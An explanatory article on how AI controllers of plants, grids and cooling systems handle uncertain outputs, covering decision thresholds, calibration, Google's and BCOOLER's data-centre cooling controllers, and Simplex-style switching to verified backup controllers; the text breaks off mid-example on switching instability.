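# What AI controllers of plants, grids and clinical equipment should do when they are uncertain

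## The choice an uncertain controller faces

Automatic controllers hold the level in a water tank, balance supply and demand on a power grid and meter a drug into a patient. Engineers have begun to give parts of that work to AI components, meaning software that learned its behaviour from data or runs on a language model. Sooner or later such a component produces an output too uncertain to rely on, and the plant keeps running while someone investigates. A valve is always in some position, so leaving it unchanged is also a choice, and can also do harm. Control engineers faced this problem long before machine learning, and much of the best evidence comes from automation that doesn't use it. Machine learning adds new ways for a controller to be wrong, including misestimating its own uncertainty.

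### The control loop

Operational technology (OT) is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency, divides into a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to the controller, which computes a response using a control algorithm and a setpoint, the target value for that property. The actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, then acts on the process, and the sensor measures the result. Loops are often nested, with one computing the setpoint for another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

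An AI component can sit at several places in this arrangement. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from six other countries, sorts AI uses by the Purdue model, a standard layering of plant networks. Field devices are level 0, local controllers level 1, supervisory systems levels 2 and 3, and business networks levels 4 and 5. Predictive machine-learning models typically work in levels 0 to 3 and language models in levels 4 and 5. Some modern local controllers already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing, while many supervisory uses only advise an operator.

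The choice of fallback depends less on the AI component's layer than on what sits between the component and the plant. If the component only advises, a person decides whether to act on its advice. If it writes setpoints, a conventional control loop keeps holding the last setpoint when the component stops sending new ones. If it drives the actuator directly, nothing sits in between unless the designers add something. CISA urges caution with direct control because trouble can escalate before operators notice it.

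### Where the uncertainty comes from

The most obvious source of uncertainty is a bad or missing reading, as when a thermometer drifts, a flow meter clogs or fog blocks a camera's view. Machine-learned perception adds its own errors. The US National Academies' study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists gaps in the training data, wrong labels and accidental correlations among the causes. One classifier that distinguished bears from dogs, for example, relied on the snow in the background.

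A reading can also be accurate but describe conditions the training data did not cover. The National Academies call this distribution shift and trace it to three causes: the training data covered part of the operating range poorly, the data came from a simulation that differs from the real plant, or cases that were rare in training became common. A change to the production process can have the same effect. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from missing knowledge and more data could reduce it.

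Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that remains no matter how much data of the same kind engineers collect. Two identical readings can precede different outcomes, either because the process is noisy or because something important isn't measured. A better sensor sometimes helps.

Communication can also fail when the sensor and the model are both working. A control centre typically polls its field devices at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), and when a poll fails, the latest reading starts to go out of date. NIST distinguishes loss of view, where the operator can no longer see the process, from loss of control, where commands no longer arrive. It also describes how a failed microwave link could lead to a cascading grid failure. A large generating unit goes offline because it can't be monitored, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance spreads across the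 grid.

These differences matter because a single confidence score, a system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right, does not cover them all. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that may decline to answer and distinguishes two grounds for declining. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right answer in some region of its inputs, because the same input can lead to different outcomes or because the model has the wrong form. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike anything in the training set. Many standard predictors learn how outputs relate to inputs but not which inputs are usual, so they can return a high score for a plant state that never occurred in training. A designer therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, or something like an ensemble, a set of models whose disagreement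 indicates missing knowledge.

Novelty checks also have a serious weakness. The National Academies explain that a neural network learns to represent only the features its training task required. If a new condition differs from the old ones in a way that never varied in training, the detector may miss it. Engineers can't fully test for this before deployment because they would need a representative sample of unexpected conditions.

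### Four defaults

A fallback is whatever takes over when the plant does not use the AI component's output. Designers have four basic options.

The controller can stop the process. In a rail example from NIST, the control system halts a train before it enters a flooded section of track. Stopping works there because a stationary train on dry track is unlikely to hurt anyone for some time. But stopping a cooling circuit is dangerous because whatever it was cooling keeps producing heat. NIST notes that valves which fail in the closed position may harm cooling. It also warns repeatedly that operators cannot always shut a plant down and restart it when they find an anomaly.

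The controller can hold its last value. Holding assumes that conditions will stay roughly as they were, which becomes less likely as time passes. Suppose a valve feeding a water tank remains where it was when the signal failed. The level stays constant while inflow matches demand. If demand then falls and the level starts to rise by one centimetre a minute, a tank with 60 centimetres to spare overflows in an hour.

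An uncertain controller can hand over to a simpler backup controller that engineers have checked in advance. In a sewage pumping station, a learned scheduler might run the pumps when electricity is cheap, while a float switch stands ready to start them when the water is high and stop them when it is low. The float switch wastes money, but it needs no forecast or network. The handover must happen while the backup can still keep the plant within its safety limits. Engineers call the states where this is possible the recoverable set. If the water is already near the brim and is flowing in faster than the pumps can remove it, switching to the float switch will not prevent an overflow.

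The system can call a person. In NIST's example, a sensor detects high temperature in a server room and control-room staff switch on an auxiliary air conditioner. This works when the process is slow enough for someone to read the alarm, understand it and act, but NIST notes that people may not be able to keep up reliably with faster processes. Frequent calls can also cause problems. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead them into further errors. It also warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand.

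An uncertain controller has options between trusting the output and abandoning it. The National Academies argue that a system with imperfect sensing should hedge. A vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which limits the damage if the object is a hazard and also improves the view. A process controller can similarly take smaller steps and request a second measurement, if the process allows time.

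### Safe, secure, and the difference between them

A safe state is a condition of the plant or patient in which harm is acceptably unlikely for a stated length of time. The tank with its valve held open is safe for only an hour, so a designer who writes "hold last value" without a time limit has not specified a safe state.

Engineers call a design fail-safe if it moves to a safe state when it fails, often by stopping. A fail-operational design keeps performing its essential function after a failure, usually through redundancy or a reduced operating mode. The train can be fail-safe, but the cooling circuit has to be fail-operational at least until the heat source has cooled, because until then there is no safe state without coolant.

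A secure state, by contrast, is one in which the system blocks unauthorised commands or access. CISA uses "safety" only for physical harm and "security" only for the protection of information and information systems. Door locks show how the two can conflict. A magnetic lock needs current to hold, so a power cut lets people leave a burning building but also lets anyone walk in. Some electric strikes (the powered part of the frame that catches the latch) need current to release, so a power cut keeps intruders out but, if the door has no mechanical exit handle, also traps the people inside. Fitting a handle on the inside removes most of the conflict, because leaving and entering then no longer depend on the same mechanism.

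Remote links pose the same problem, and a solution is harder to find. If a plant cuts its outside connection on suspicion of an intrusion, both the intruder and the remote operator lose access, and the operator can no longer see or correct the process. NIST tells organisations to choose whether each boundary permits or blocks all communications when it fails. For high-impact systems, it adds alternate communication paths so that a lost link does not cause a safety event. NIST similarly advises that malware protection tools in a plant notify someone rather than quarantine a file, since the plant might need that file to keep running.

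An AI component makes this conflict harder to resolve, because a strange input can come from a broken sensor, an unfamiliar operating condition or an attack, and these may look alike when the controller has to act. Cutting the link to the remote operator is a reasonable response to an attack, but it may be the worst response to a broken sensor, since the operator might be the only person able to notice the fault.

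### When to act and when to fall back

CISA asks owners to set thresholds at which a plant reverts to non-AI systems. A short calculation gives such a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the AI component's output is wrong, meaning off by more than some tolerance, since the output is usually a number and no number is exactly right. Let *G* be the gain from using a right output, *L* the loss from using a wrong one, and *F* the loss from reverting to the non-AI system.

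Acting on the output loses *L* with probability *p* and gains *G* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is *pL* − (1 − *p*)*G*. Falling back costs *F*. The controller should therefore act only if

*pL* − (1 − *p*)*G* < *F*,

which rearranges to

*p* < (*G* + *F*) / (*G* + *L*).

If the possible gain is 100 (a little energy saved, say), the possible loss is 10,000 (a damaged compressor) and the fallback has no gain or loss, the threshold is 100/10,100, so the controller should act only if *p* is below about 1%. At these stakes, the plant would do better without an AI component that is right 98% of the time, because its 2% error rate is above the threshold.

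Hendrickx and colleagues trace the study of models that may decline to answer back to 1970 papers by Chow and by Hellman. In the standard form of Chow's rule, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and declining carries a penalty of *c*. The model should then answer only if its probability of error is below *c*, which is the inequality above with *L* = 1, *G* = 0 and *F* = *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the model answers whenever its probability of being right exceeds 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A plant engineer therefore only needs to know which side of the threshold *p* falls on.

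*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain significant errors and proposed using several thresholds instead of one.

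### When the stated confidence is wrong

The relevant property is calibration, or how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The National Academies' test is that predictions assigned a probability of 0.99 must be correct 99% of the time.

Suppose that the AI component in the example reports an error probability of 0.5%. That is below the threshold, so the controller acts, expecting a net gain of 49.5 per action (99.5 in expected gains minus 50 in expected losses). If the true probability is 3%, the expected net loss is 0.03 × 10,000 − 0.97 × 100, or 203 per action. The controller has followed the rule correctly but loses money or equipment on average. An error of only 2.5 percentage points in the reported probability is enough to cause this because the stakes make the threshold so low.

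A component can be in this position and still pass an overall test. For example, a component with an error rate of 0.45% in ordinary weather and 3% in the hottest 2% of hours has an average error rate of almost exactly 0.5%. If it always reports a 0.5% chance of error, it looks well calibrated over the year, but that figure is one-sixth of the true rate in the hottest hours, when the plant is under most strain. This is a good reason to follow the National Academies' advice to measure error rates and calibration separately within each operating scenario.

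Measuring the error rate takes many trials. A controller with a true error rate of 3% would still complete 100 independent actions without a mistake about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, engineers need roughly 300 independent, error-free actions in each scenario that matters. The National Academies observe that calibration generally takes comparatively little data, provided that the data closely resemble what the system will encounter in use. That condition is hard to meet for rare scenarios.

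### What the fallback costs

Setting *F* to zero simplified the arithmetic, but *F* is seldom zero in practice. A stop loses production and may bring a difficult restart. A held value becomes outdated as conditions change. A person called to the controls has to leave other work and may misjudge a situation they have just joined. *F* must also include the risk that the fallback fails outright. For example, a stop that loses 300 in output and carries a 2% chance of a 10,000 accident has an expected cost of 500.

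With *G* and *L* as before, the threshold moves a long way as *F* changes:

| Fallback cost *F* | Act only if *p* is below | Better choice at a true *p* of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| −60 (a backup controller that still earns 60) | 0.4% | Fall back |
| 0 | 1.0% | Fall back |
| 203 | 3.0% | Either |
| 500 | 5.9% | Act |
| 2,000 | 20.8% | Act |

The top row shows why a good backup is worth investing in. When the backup provides most of the benefit of the AI component, the plant loses little by using the AI component only when confidence in its output is very high. In the bottom row, where falling back is hazardous, it is better to act on an output that has a one-in-six chance of being wrong. Because that risk is uncomfortable, the sensible response is usually to build a better fallback before turning the AI component on.

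The plant incurs *F* at every false alarm, and false alarms can outnumber correct ones. A runtime monitor is the check that decides during operation whether the plant uses the AI component's action. Suppose it flags 95% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones. If 0.5% of outputs are wrong, then of 10,000 outputs the monitor flags about 47 that are wrong and 199 that are right. A flagged output therefore has about a 19% chance of being wrong, and about four in five interventions are needless fallbacks, meaning switches to the fallback when the AI component's output would have been safe. With the same monitor accuracy, the plant should heed the flag if *F* is 500 but would do slightly better to ignore it if *F* is 2,000.

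*F* also varies with the plant's operating conditions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), which deals with numerical outputs of the kind a controller produces, defines the cost of declining as a function of the input, *c*(*x*), so the threshold changes with the situation. In a cooling circuit, closing the valve might do almost no harm while the machinery idles and a great deal at full load. A designer who sets one confidence threshold for both conditions will get it wrong in at least one of them.

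## Cooling plants run by a learned controller

Some of the most detailed public accounts of AI directly controlling heavy equipment come from cooling plants. Stopping is as poor a default in a data centre as in any other cooling circuit, but these plants already have the conventional controller that ran them before the AI was installed. The main downside of switching back to it is higher electricity use, so a designer can have the system reject any AI action that looks doubtful.

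### From recommendations to direct control at Google

Google's first system only recommended changes, which operators vetted and carried out themselves. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained an ensemble of neural networks on historical readings from thousands of sensors. The ensemble predicted power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended change would keep both within operating limits.

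The 40% in the title is the reduction in cooling energy that the company reported from a test in a live data centre. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says the claim was criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility. It attributes that criticism to *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* by Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018). However, Google employees wrote the 2018 paper, and its introduction cites the DeepMind work as a successful demonstration.

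The operators found that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could make the changes itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that it now did so in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the sensors, predicts the energy use that would follow from different combinations of settings, and sends the best permitted combination back to the plant. They list eight safety mechanisms:

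1. The AI component estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops those with low confidence.
2. The cloud software checks the chosen action against limits that the operators set, and the local control system then checks it against its own limits.
3. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
4. A monitor watches continuously for violations of the safety limits.
5. If the AI component violates a limit, the plant automatically switches to a "neutral state".
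6. The switch is gradual, to avoid sudden changes to the equipment.
7. Conventional rules remain available as a backup when the plant leaves AI control.
8. Operators can override the AI component at any time.

Google has not publicly specified the neutral state. It could be the conventional rules, a set of cautious fixed setpoints or the last accepted settings. Fixed setpoints that suit a mild night might provide too little cooling on a hot afternoon, while the last accepted settings might include the setting that caused the violation. Gamble and Gao also don't give a confidence threshold or report how often the plants left AI control, so outsiders can't tell how cautious the system was in practice.

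The reported improvement grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. It compares the energy each plant used per unit of cooling with the same measure before AI control. These are the company's own figures, and a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the controller's effect from changes in weather, load or equipment. The 40% figure from 2016 used a different measure, so the lower percentages here are not evidence that savings fell when the operators stepped back.

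The company deliberately restricted the AI component to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao say this traded energy savings for safety and reliability, but do not say how much the company gave up. A narrow range probably keeps the AI component closer to conditions it has data for. It probably also means that the plant is already near its usual settings when the conventional rules take over.

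### How BCOOLER filters its actions

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is the nearest public description of such an algorithm. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems. They call their controller BCOOLER and say that its core resembles the one in Google's data centres. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from recorded results which actions earn the most reward, in this case for low energy use.

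BCOOLER ran chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. It controlled the valves and compressors indirectly, by sending setpoints and on/off commands to the building management system, which ran its own safety checks and could change a command before passing it on. BCOOLER made a new decision every five minutes and had about one minute to compute it.

The controller starts by listing candidate actions, each a combination of 12 settings, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps in use. Even with four values for each continuous setting, there are about 10 million combinations. Rules on the settings themselves, such as a maximum chiller setpoint, cut this to roughly 100,000. The software can enforce these rules exactly, because they depend only on the settings it is about to send. Most candidates are close to the current settings, with a few further away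 in case the plant needs a larger change.

An ensemble of ten neural networks then evaluates each candidate. Each network takes 50 sensor values and the candidate's 12 settings, and predicts average power use over the next 15 minutes. It also predicts the highest or lowest value each of 24 constrained measurements will reach in that time. These measurements depend on weather and demand as well as the action, so BCOOLER can only forecast whether they will stay within their limits.

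The next step is the pessimistic filter. For a measurement with an upper limit *u*, let *μ* be the average of the ten predictions and *σ* their standard deviation, a measure of how much the networks disagree. BCOOLER keeps the action only if

*μ* + *ασ* ≤ *u*,

where *α* is a number the designers choose. A larger *α* demands more room between the prediction and the limit when the networks disagree.

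Suppose the water must not exceed 48°F (about 9°C) and *α* is 2. One action has a mean prediction of 46.5°F and a deviation of 1.0°F, so the filter computes 48.5°F and discards it. Another has a mean of 47.0°F and a deviation of 0.3°F, which gives 47.6°F, so the filter keeps it. The filter rejects the action with the lower mean because the networks' predictions for it vary more.

In the live system, Luo and colleagues set *α* to 1. The first action would then score 47.5 and pass. If actual temperatures followed a bell curve with the ensemble's mean and deviation, an action exactly at the filter's boundary would break the limit about 16% of the time with *α* = 1 and 2.3% with *α* = 2. Those percentages hold only if the ensemble's deviation is well calibrated, and Luo and colleagues report no test of that.

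BCOOLER then chooses among the surviving actions. In 95% of decisions, it adds the deviation of the networks' energy predictions to their mean and takes the action with the lowest total, which favours savings the networks predict consistently. In the other 5%, or about 14 decisions a day, it does the reverse and favours actions whose energy use is uncertain. Without these experiments, it would repeat familiar actions and never collect data on the others. The filter runs first, so if its predictions are right, an experiment may waste electricity but won't break a limit.

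The designers also wrote rules to decide how many chillers to run, and left the remaining settings to the networks. A chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so turning one off safely required forecasting demand two hours ahead, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

### When no action survives

When the filter discarded every candidate, BCOOLER gave control back to the Sequence of Operations, the rule-based program that normally ran the plant. Control also returned automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount. Both Trane and the BCOOLER team could switch BCOOLER off by hand whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to turn it back on manually. The rule-based program also ran the plant at the start, and BCOOLER's recommendations had no effect until an operator enabled AI control.

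If a sensor reading did not arrive in the current five-minute window, the software could use a milder fallback and fill a small gap with data from a limited period before it. This applies the hold-last-value default to an input, with a time limit.

In these buildings, the list of allowed actions was often empty because of the constraints themselves, not because the plant was in danger. Facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Together with Trane and the BCOOLER team, they arrived at 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on the measurements. Some depended on values that the managers had picked, and certain combinations ruled out every action. For example, if one rule requires a water setpoint of at least 44°F while two chillers run, and another requires at most 43°F above a certain load, no setpoint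 satisfies both when two chillers are running and the load is high.

The team found such conflicts when BCOOLER produced no action, and worked with Trane to remove them. They found other problems by comparing BCOOLER's choices with those of the rule-based program, which sometimes took actions that BCOOLER's constraints prohibited. Some limits were so tight that both controllers violated them. The rule-based program was a safe fallback because the plant had a record of running on it, even though it broke some of the limits set for the AI component.

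The rule-based program took over whenever the constraints conflicted, the networks' predictions were too uncertain or the software had a bug. This default still worked well, because the plant could keep running before anyone had diagnosed the problem. The plant went without the AI component's savings in the meantime.

### Two live tests

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for three months at each of two sites, a university and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. BCOOLER and the rule-based program controlled the plant on alternate days, so that both operated under similar weather and weekly patterns. They discarded the first two hours of data after each change of controller to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

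BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rule-based program at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within the limits on measurements about as often. This comparison is more convincing than Google's comparison with past performance, and it was fairly demanding because the engineers had tuned the rule-based program before the tests.

Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. In hot weather and at high load, the equipment was already running close to full capacity, which left less to optimise. This strengthens the case for a cautious controller, because when the plant is near full capacity, a needless fallback gives up the least savings and there is the least spare capacity to absorb a wrong action.

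The tests did not measure how much the pessimistic filter contributed. Measuring that would have required running versions with and without it for long enough to cover a range of weather, and the team didn't have time. The paper also doesn't report how often the plant reverted to its rules or how many of the discarded actions would have been safe. The results support the arrangement as a whole, including the human supervision and the repairs made along the way, but they provide no evidence that *α* = 1 is the right setting.

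### How ten networks can agree and be wrong

All ten networks in BCOOLER have the same design and learn from the same data. They differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they receive the data. Their disagreement, *σ*, is a useful sign of missing data, but it won't reveal a mistake that all ten learn from the data.

Each prediction equals the true value plus an error *b* shared by all ten networks and an error particular to that network. The shared error shifts all ten predictions by the same amount, so it has no effect on *σ*. Suppose the water will actually reach 49°F, *b* is −2°F, and the individual errors average zero with a deviation of 0.1°F. The ensemble then predicts 47.0°F with a deviation of 0.1°F. With a limit of 48°F and *α* = 2, the filter computes 47.0 + 2 × 0.1 = 47.2°F and keeps an action that will exceed the limit by 1°F. Even with *α* = 10, the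 result is 48.0°F and the filter still keeps the action.

Sensor drift can produce this kind of error. At one site, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the maximum was 45°F. With the chiller set to 45°F, the main sensor therefore read 43°F. BCOOLER learned the difference and set the chiller to 47°F, which saved energy and kept the supply within its limit.

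This correction would become a fault if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor. The same 47°F setpoint would then deliver water at 47°F, while all ten networks would still predict 45°F. BCOOLER retrained every day, but one day adds only about 300 examples, compared with roughly 10,000 for each month already in the data. The paper shows a large jump in readings after one recalibration, but it doesn't report that this sequence happened. The automatic return to the rules might catch the fault, because it responds to measured violations instead of predictions, but only after the water has become too warm.

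The team did find a more basic error shared by its early models, which often ignored the actions they were supposed to evaluate. The historical data came from the rule-based program, which used many of the same settings throughout, so a model could predict energy use accurately from the sensor readings alone. Such a model makes the same prediction for every candidate, so the filter either passes all 100,000 or rejects them all, and *σ* doesn't help distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

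Lazic and colleagues at Google had found a similar problem on the server floor. They compared a model trained on a week of data from conventional controllers with one trained on three hours of deliberate experiments within a limited range. The conventional controllers kept the air leaving each cooling unit a fixed number of degrees above the temperature of the incoming water, so a model could learn that relationship and miss the effect of the fans and valves. The model trained on the week of data had 56 times as much data, but it controlled temperature and pressure less accurately, and its cooling cost about 7% more under comparable conditions.

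Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the fault in BCOOLER's models, so Luo and colleagues wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. A test might take data from a moment when two chillers were running at low load, change the number of chillers to one, and check whether the predicted energy use changed as expected. They eventually tested a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into a single score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new model. They fixed the models by choosing the inputs to each prediction more carefully and by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though they had about ten times as much from the rule-based program. These changes sometimes increased overall prediction error, which they accepted in order to get models whose predictions responded correctly to actions.

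Searching many candidates makes any remaining errors more dangerous. If the filter wrongly passes 0.1% of 100,000 candidates, 100 bad actions remain on the list. Warmer water generally takes less energy to produce, so an action whose temperature the model underestimates is also likely to have low predicted energy use, which is what the controller selects for. Its chance of choosing a bad action can therefore be much higher than 0.1%.

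### Cooling controllers since 2025

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller that sets the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. It learned entirely from past operating data and did not experiment on the plant. They report that over more than 2,000 hours in 2024 it cut these units' energy use by 14% to 21% compared with the conventional controllers, with no violations of the temperature or operating limits.

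Most of the caution in this system comes before operation. During training, the controller loses reward when the temperature of the air supplied to the servers exceeds a threshold, and another term keeps its actions close to those in the historical data. The data centre's operator at first let it control only four of the 10 or 11 units in a room, then six, and finally all of them. In the early stages, conventional controllers still ran most of the units, so the room did not depend on the learned controller alone, but this protection ended once it controlled every unit.

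The system writes its commands directly to the cooling units. In describing the deployment, Zhan and colleagues mention no confidence threshold and no rule for returning the units to conventional control. The system averages each command with the previous four, so a single bad output has a fifth of its full effect. The averaging also slows correct responses. With one command every five minutes, a sudden change takes 20 minutes to reach full strength.

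Two thousand hours without a violation is encouraging, but even if every hour were an independent trial, the true rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as one violation in about 670 hours, or 13 a year. The energy savings are also modest relative to the equipment at risk, and this calls for a strict threshold. In one room the cooling units' power fell from about 37 to 30 kilowatts, while the servers drew roughly 600.

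Other designs correct a doubtful action instead of discarding it. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) proposes a safety layer based on a thermodynamic model. In such a layer, an optimiser typically looks for the smallest change that brings the proposed action within physical limits. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that learned by imitation and then had its actions corrected in a similar way. It had far fewer temperature violations than controllers that were only penalised for them during training. A physical model also has different weaknesses from an ensemble trained on plant data, so it may catch errors that all the networks in the ensemble share, but it still depends on accurate sensors.

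Some engineers doubt that operators will accept an opaque learned controller. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), a study of a very large supercomputer, argues for models guided by physics, conservative estimates of savings and explicit safety checks. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* favours conventional optimisation on a physical model, partly because its calculations are transparent and repeatable.

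Commercial use is nevertheless moving towards plants that change faster and leave less room for error. The cooling company Phaidra (2026) announced that its reinforcement-learning agent sets coolant temperatures in live data centres running AI workloads, where power demand can jump from idle to maximum within seconds. Phaidra says that conventional controllers respond three to five minutes late, and that its agent reduces the resulting temperature overshoot by 75% to 80% because it reacts to power use before the coolant warms. It also says that data centres can then safely run with warmer coolant, which saves energy.

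Running the coolant warmer can make it unsafe to fall back on the conventional controller. Suppose the limit is 45°C, the coolant normally runs at 38°C, and a surge adds 5°C under the conventional controller but only 1.25°C under the agent. The coolant then peaks at 43°C under the conventional controller and 39.25°C under the agent, both below the limit. If the operator raises the normal temperature by 4°C to save energy, the peak under the agent is still only 43.25°C, but under the conventional controller it would be 47°C. The plant would have to lower the coolant temperature before switching to the conventional controller, and a surge might arrive first.

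## Switching to a verified backup controller

A backup controller only helps if the plant switches to it in time. In the earlier coolant example, the conventional controller could not absorb a surge once the coolant was at 42°C, so the plant would have had to switch before the coolant passed 40°C. Control engineers have a standard design for finding that point in advance and switching when the plant reaches it. They developed it in the 1990s to upgrade the software of a running plant without trusting the new version. The design also suits AI components because nobody needs to understand how they arrive at their outputs.

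### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this design Simplex. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the principle behind it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, describes switching between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one to get the features of the first and the safety of the second. Sha also considered whether engineers should build several different versions of a program instead. According to Foo's slides on the article, which share its title, he concluded that reliability depends less on diversity than on a simple, reliable core that can maintain the critical functions.

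In a simple software example, a fast but untrusted program sorts a list, and a checker confirms that the result is in order and has the same items as the original. If the check fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again. A plant can't always start again like this. If a controller pumps water into a tank, the water is already there by the time anyone checks the result, so the check has to come before the action.

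*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the wider family of such methods, divides the design into a primary controller that engineers may not be able to verify fully, a backup controller, and a monitor with a switch. In each control cycle, the primary controller (here, the AI) proposes an action, and the monitor works out what state that action could put the plant in. If the backup could still keep the plant safe from that state, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

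Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, which can all be much simpler than the AI component. But all three have to work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. If all the software runs on one computer and that computer crashes, the backup is lost too.

Some designs don't require engineers to verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes one that checks the backup's commands during operation instead. The monitor accepts a new action only if it has also found a sequence of backup commands that would keep the system safe afterwards. If the next check fails or takes too long, the system follows the last sequence that passed. Mehmood and colleagues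 proved that their design is safe and used it to prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural-network controllers sometimes proposed unsafe commands. The checks add computation to every cycle.

### The last safe moment to switch

The safe set contains every state that satisfies the plant's safety limits. The recoverable set is smaller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it as the states from which the backup can keep the plant inside the recoverable set from then on. A plant can be in the safe set but outside the recoverable set, like a car that is still on the road but going too fast for the next bend.

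Suppose a tank overflows at 10 m. The inlet can raise the level by at most 0.02 m/s, and 70 seconds pass between the monitor detecting a problem and the backup stopping the rise. The level sensor may be wrong by up to 0.2 m in either direction. A monitor that waits for a reading of 10 m acts far too late. Even with a perfect sensor, the inlet could add another 1.4 m of water before the backup stopped the rise. If the sensor reads 0.2 m low, the reading never reaches 10 m, because the tank overflows when the reading is 9.8 m.

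The monitor therefore has to subtract both margins from the limit:

switch level = 10 − (0.02 × 70) − 0.2 = 8.4 m.

If the sensor reads 8.4 m, the water could really be at 8.6 m. It could then rise another 1.4 m before the backup stops it, which would bring it just to the rim.

When sensing is worse, the monitor has to switch to the backup controller at a lower level. Readings are continuous in the original case. If they arrive every 30 seconds instead, the level can rise another 0.6 m before the monitor detects the change.

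| Sensing | Switch to the backup at |
|---|---|
| Error of 0.2 m, continuous readings | 8.4 m |
| Error of 0.6 m, continuous readings | 8.0 m |
| Error of 0.2 m, a reading every 30 seconds | 7.8 m |
| Error of 0.6 m, a reading every 30 seconds | 7.4 m |

An operator who wants to keep the tank at around 7.6 m can use the AI component in the first three cases but not in the last. Poor sensors therefore cost money even when nothing goes wrong, because they force the plant to switch to the backup controller more often.

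The margin also assumes the fastest possible rise. If the level is rising at only 0.005 m/s, switching at 8.4 m leaves more than a metre of the tank unused. The monitor could use the current rate instead, but if someone then opened the inlet fully during the 70 seconds, the backup would act too late. The cautious calculation is worth the lost capacity unless something physical, such as a narrower inlet pipe, rules out the faster rise.

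Real plants have many interacting measurements, so the recoverable set is a region rather than a single level. For a simple linear backup controller, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* describes it as an ellipsoid around the setpoint. A common way to set the trigger, given in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to shrink the region by the fastest rate of change multiplied by the length of a time step. The tank calculation does this in one dimension, with a 70-second step. For more complicated plants, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between formulas worked out in advance, which are quick to check but may be very conservative, and methods that calculate in more detail when a prediction leaves the known region, which take more computing time.

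### Returning control to the AI component

The plant also needs a rule for when to return control to the AI component. If control passes to the backup at 8.4 m and returns as soon as the level is below 8.4 m, small waves could make it switch back and forth many times a minute. Returning control at 7.5 m prevents this, because the water then needs at least 45 seconds to rise to 8.4 m again. The monitor can also keep checking the AI component's proposals while the backup runs the plant, and return control only after they have been acceptable for some time.

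Rapid switching is worse than a nuisance. Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, describe a well-known result in control theory: switching quickly between controllers can make a plant unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. A small invented example shows how. Let *x* and *y* be how far a plant's temperature and pressure are from their targets. In each step, the AI component changes them to

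*x* → 0.5*x* + 2*y*, *y* → 0.5*y*,

and the backup changes them to

*x* → 0.5*x*, *y* → 2*x* + 0.5*y*.

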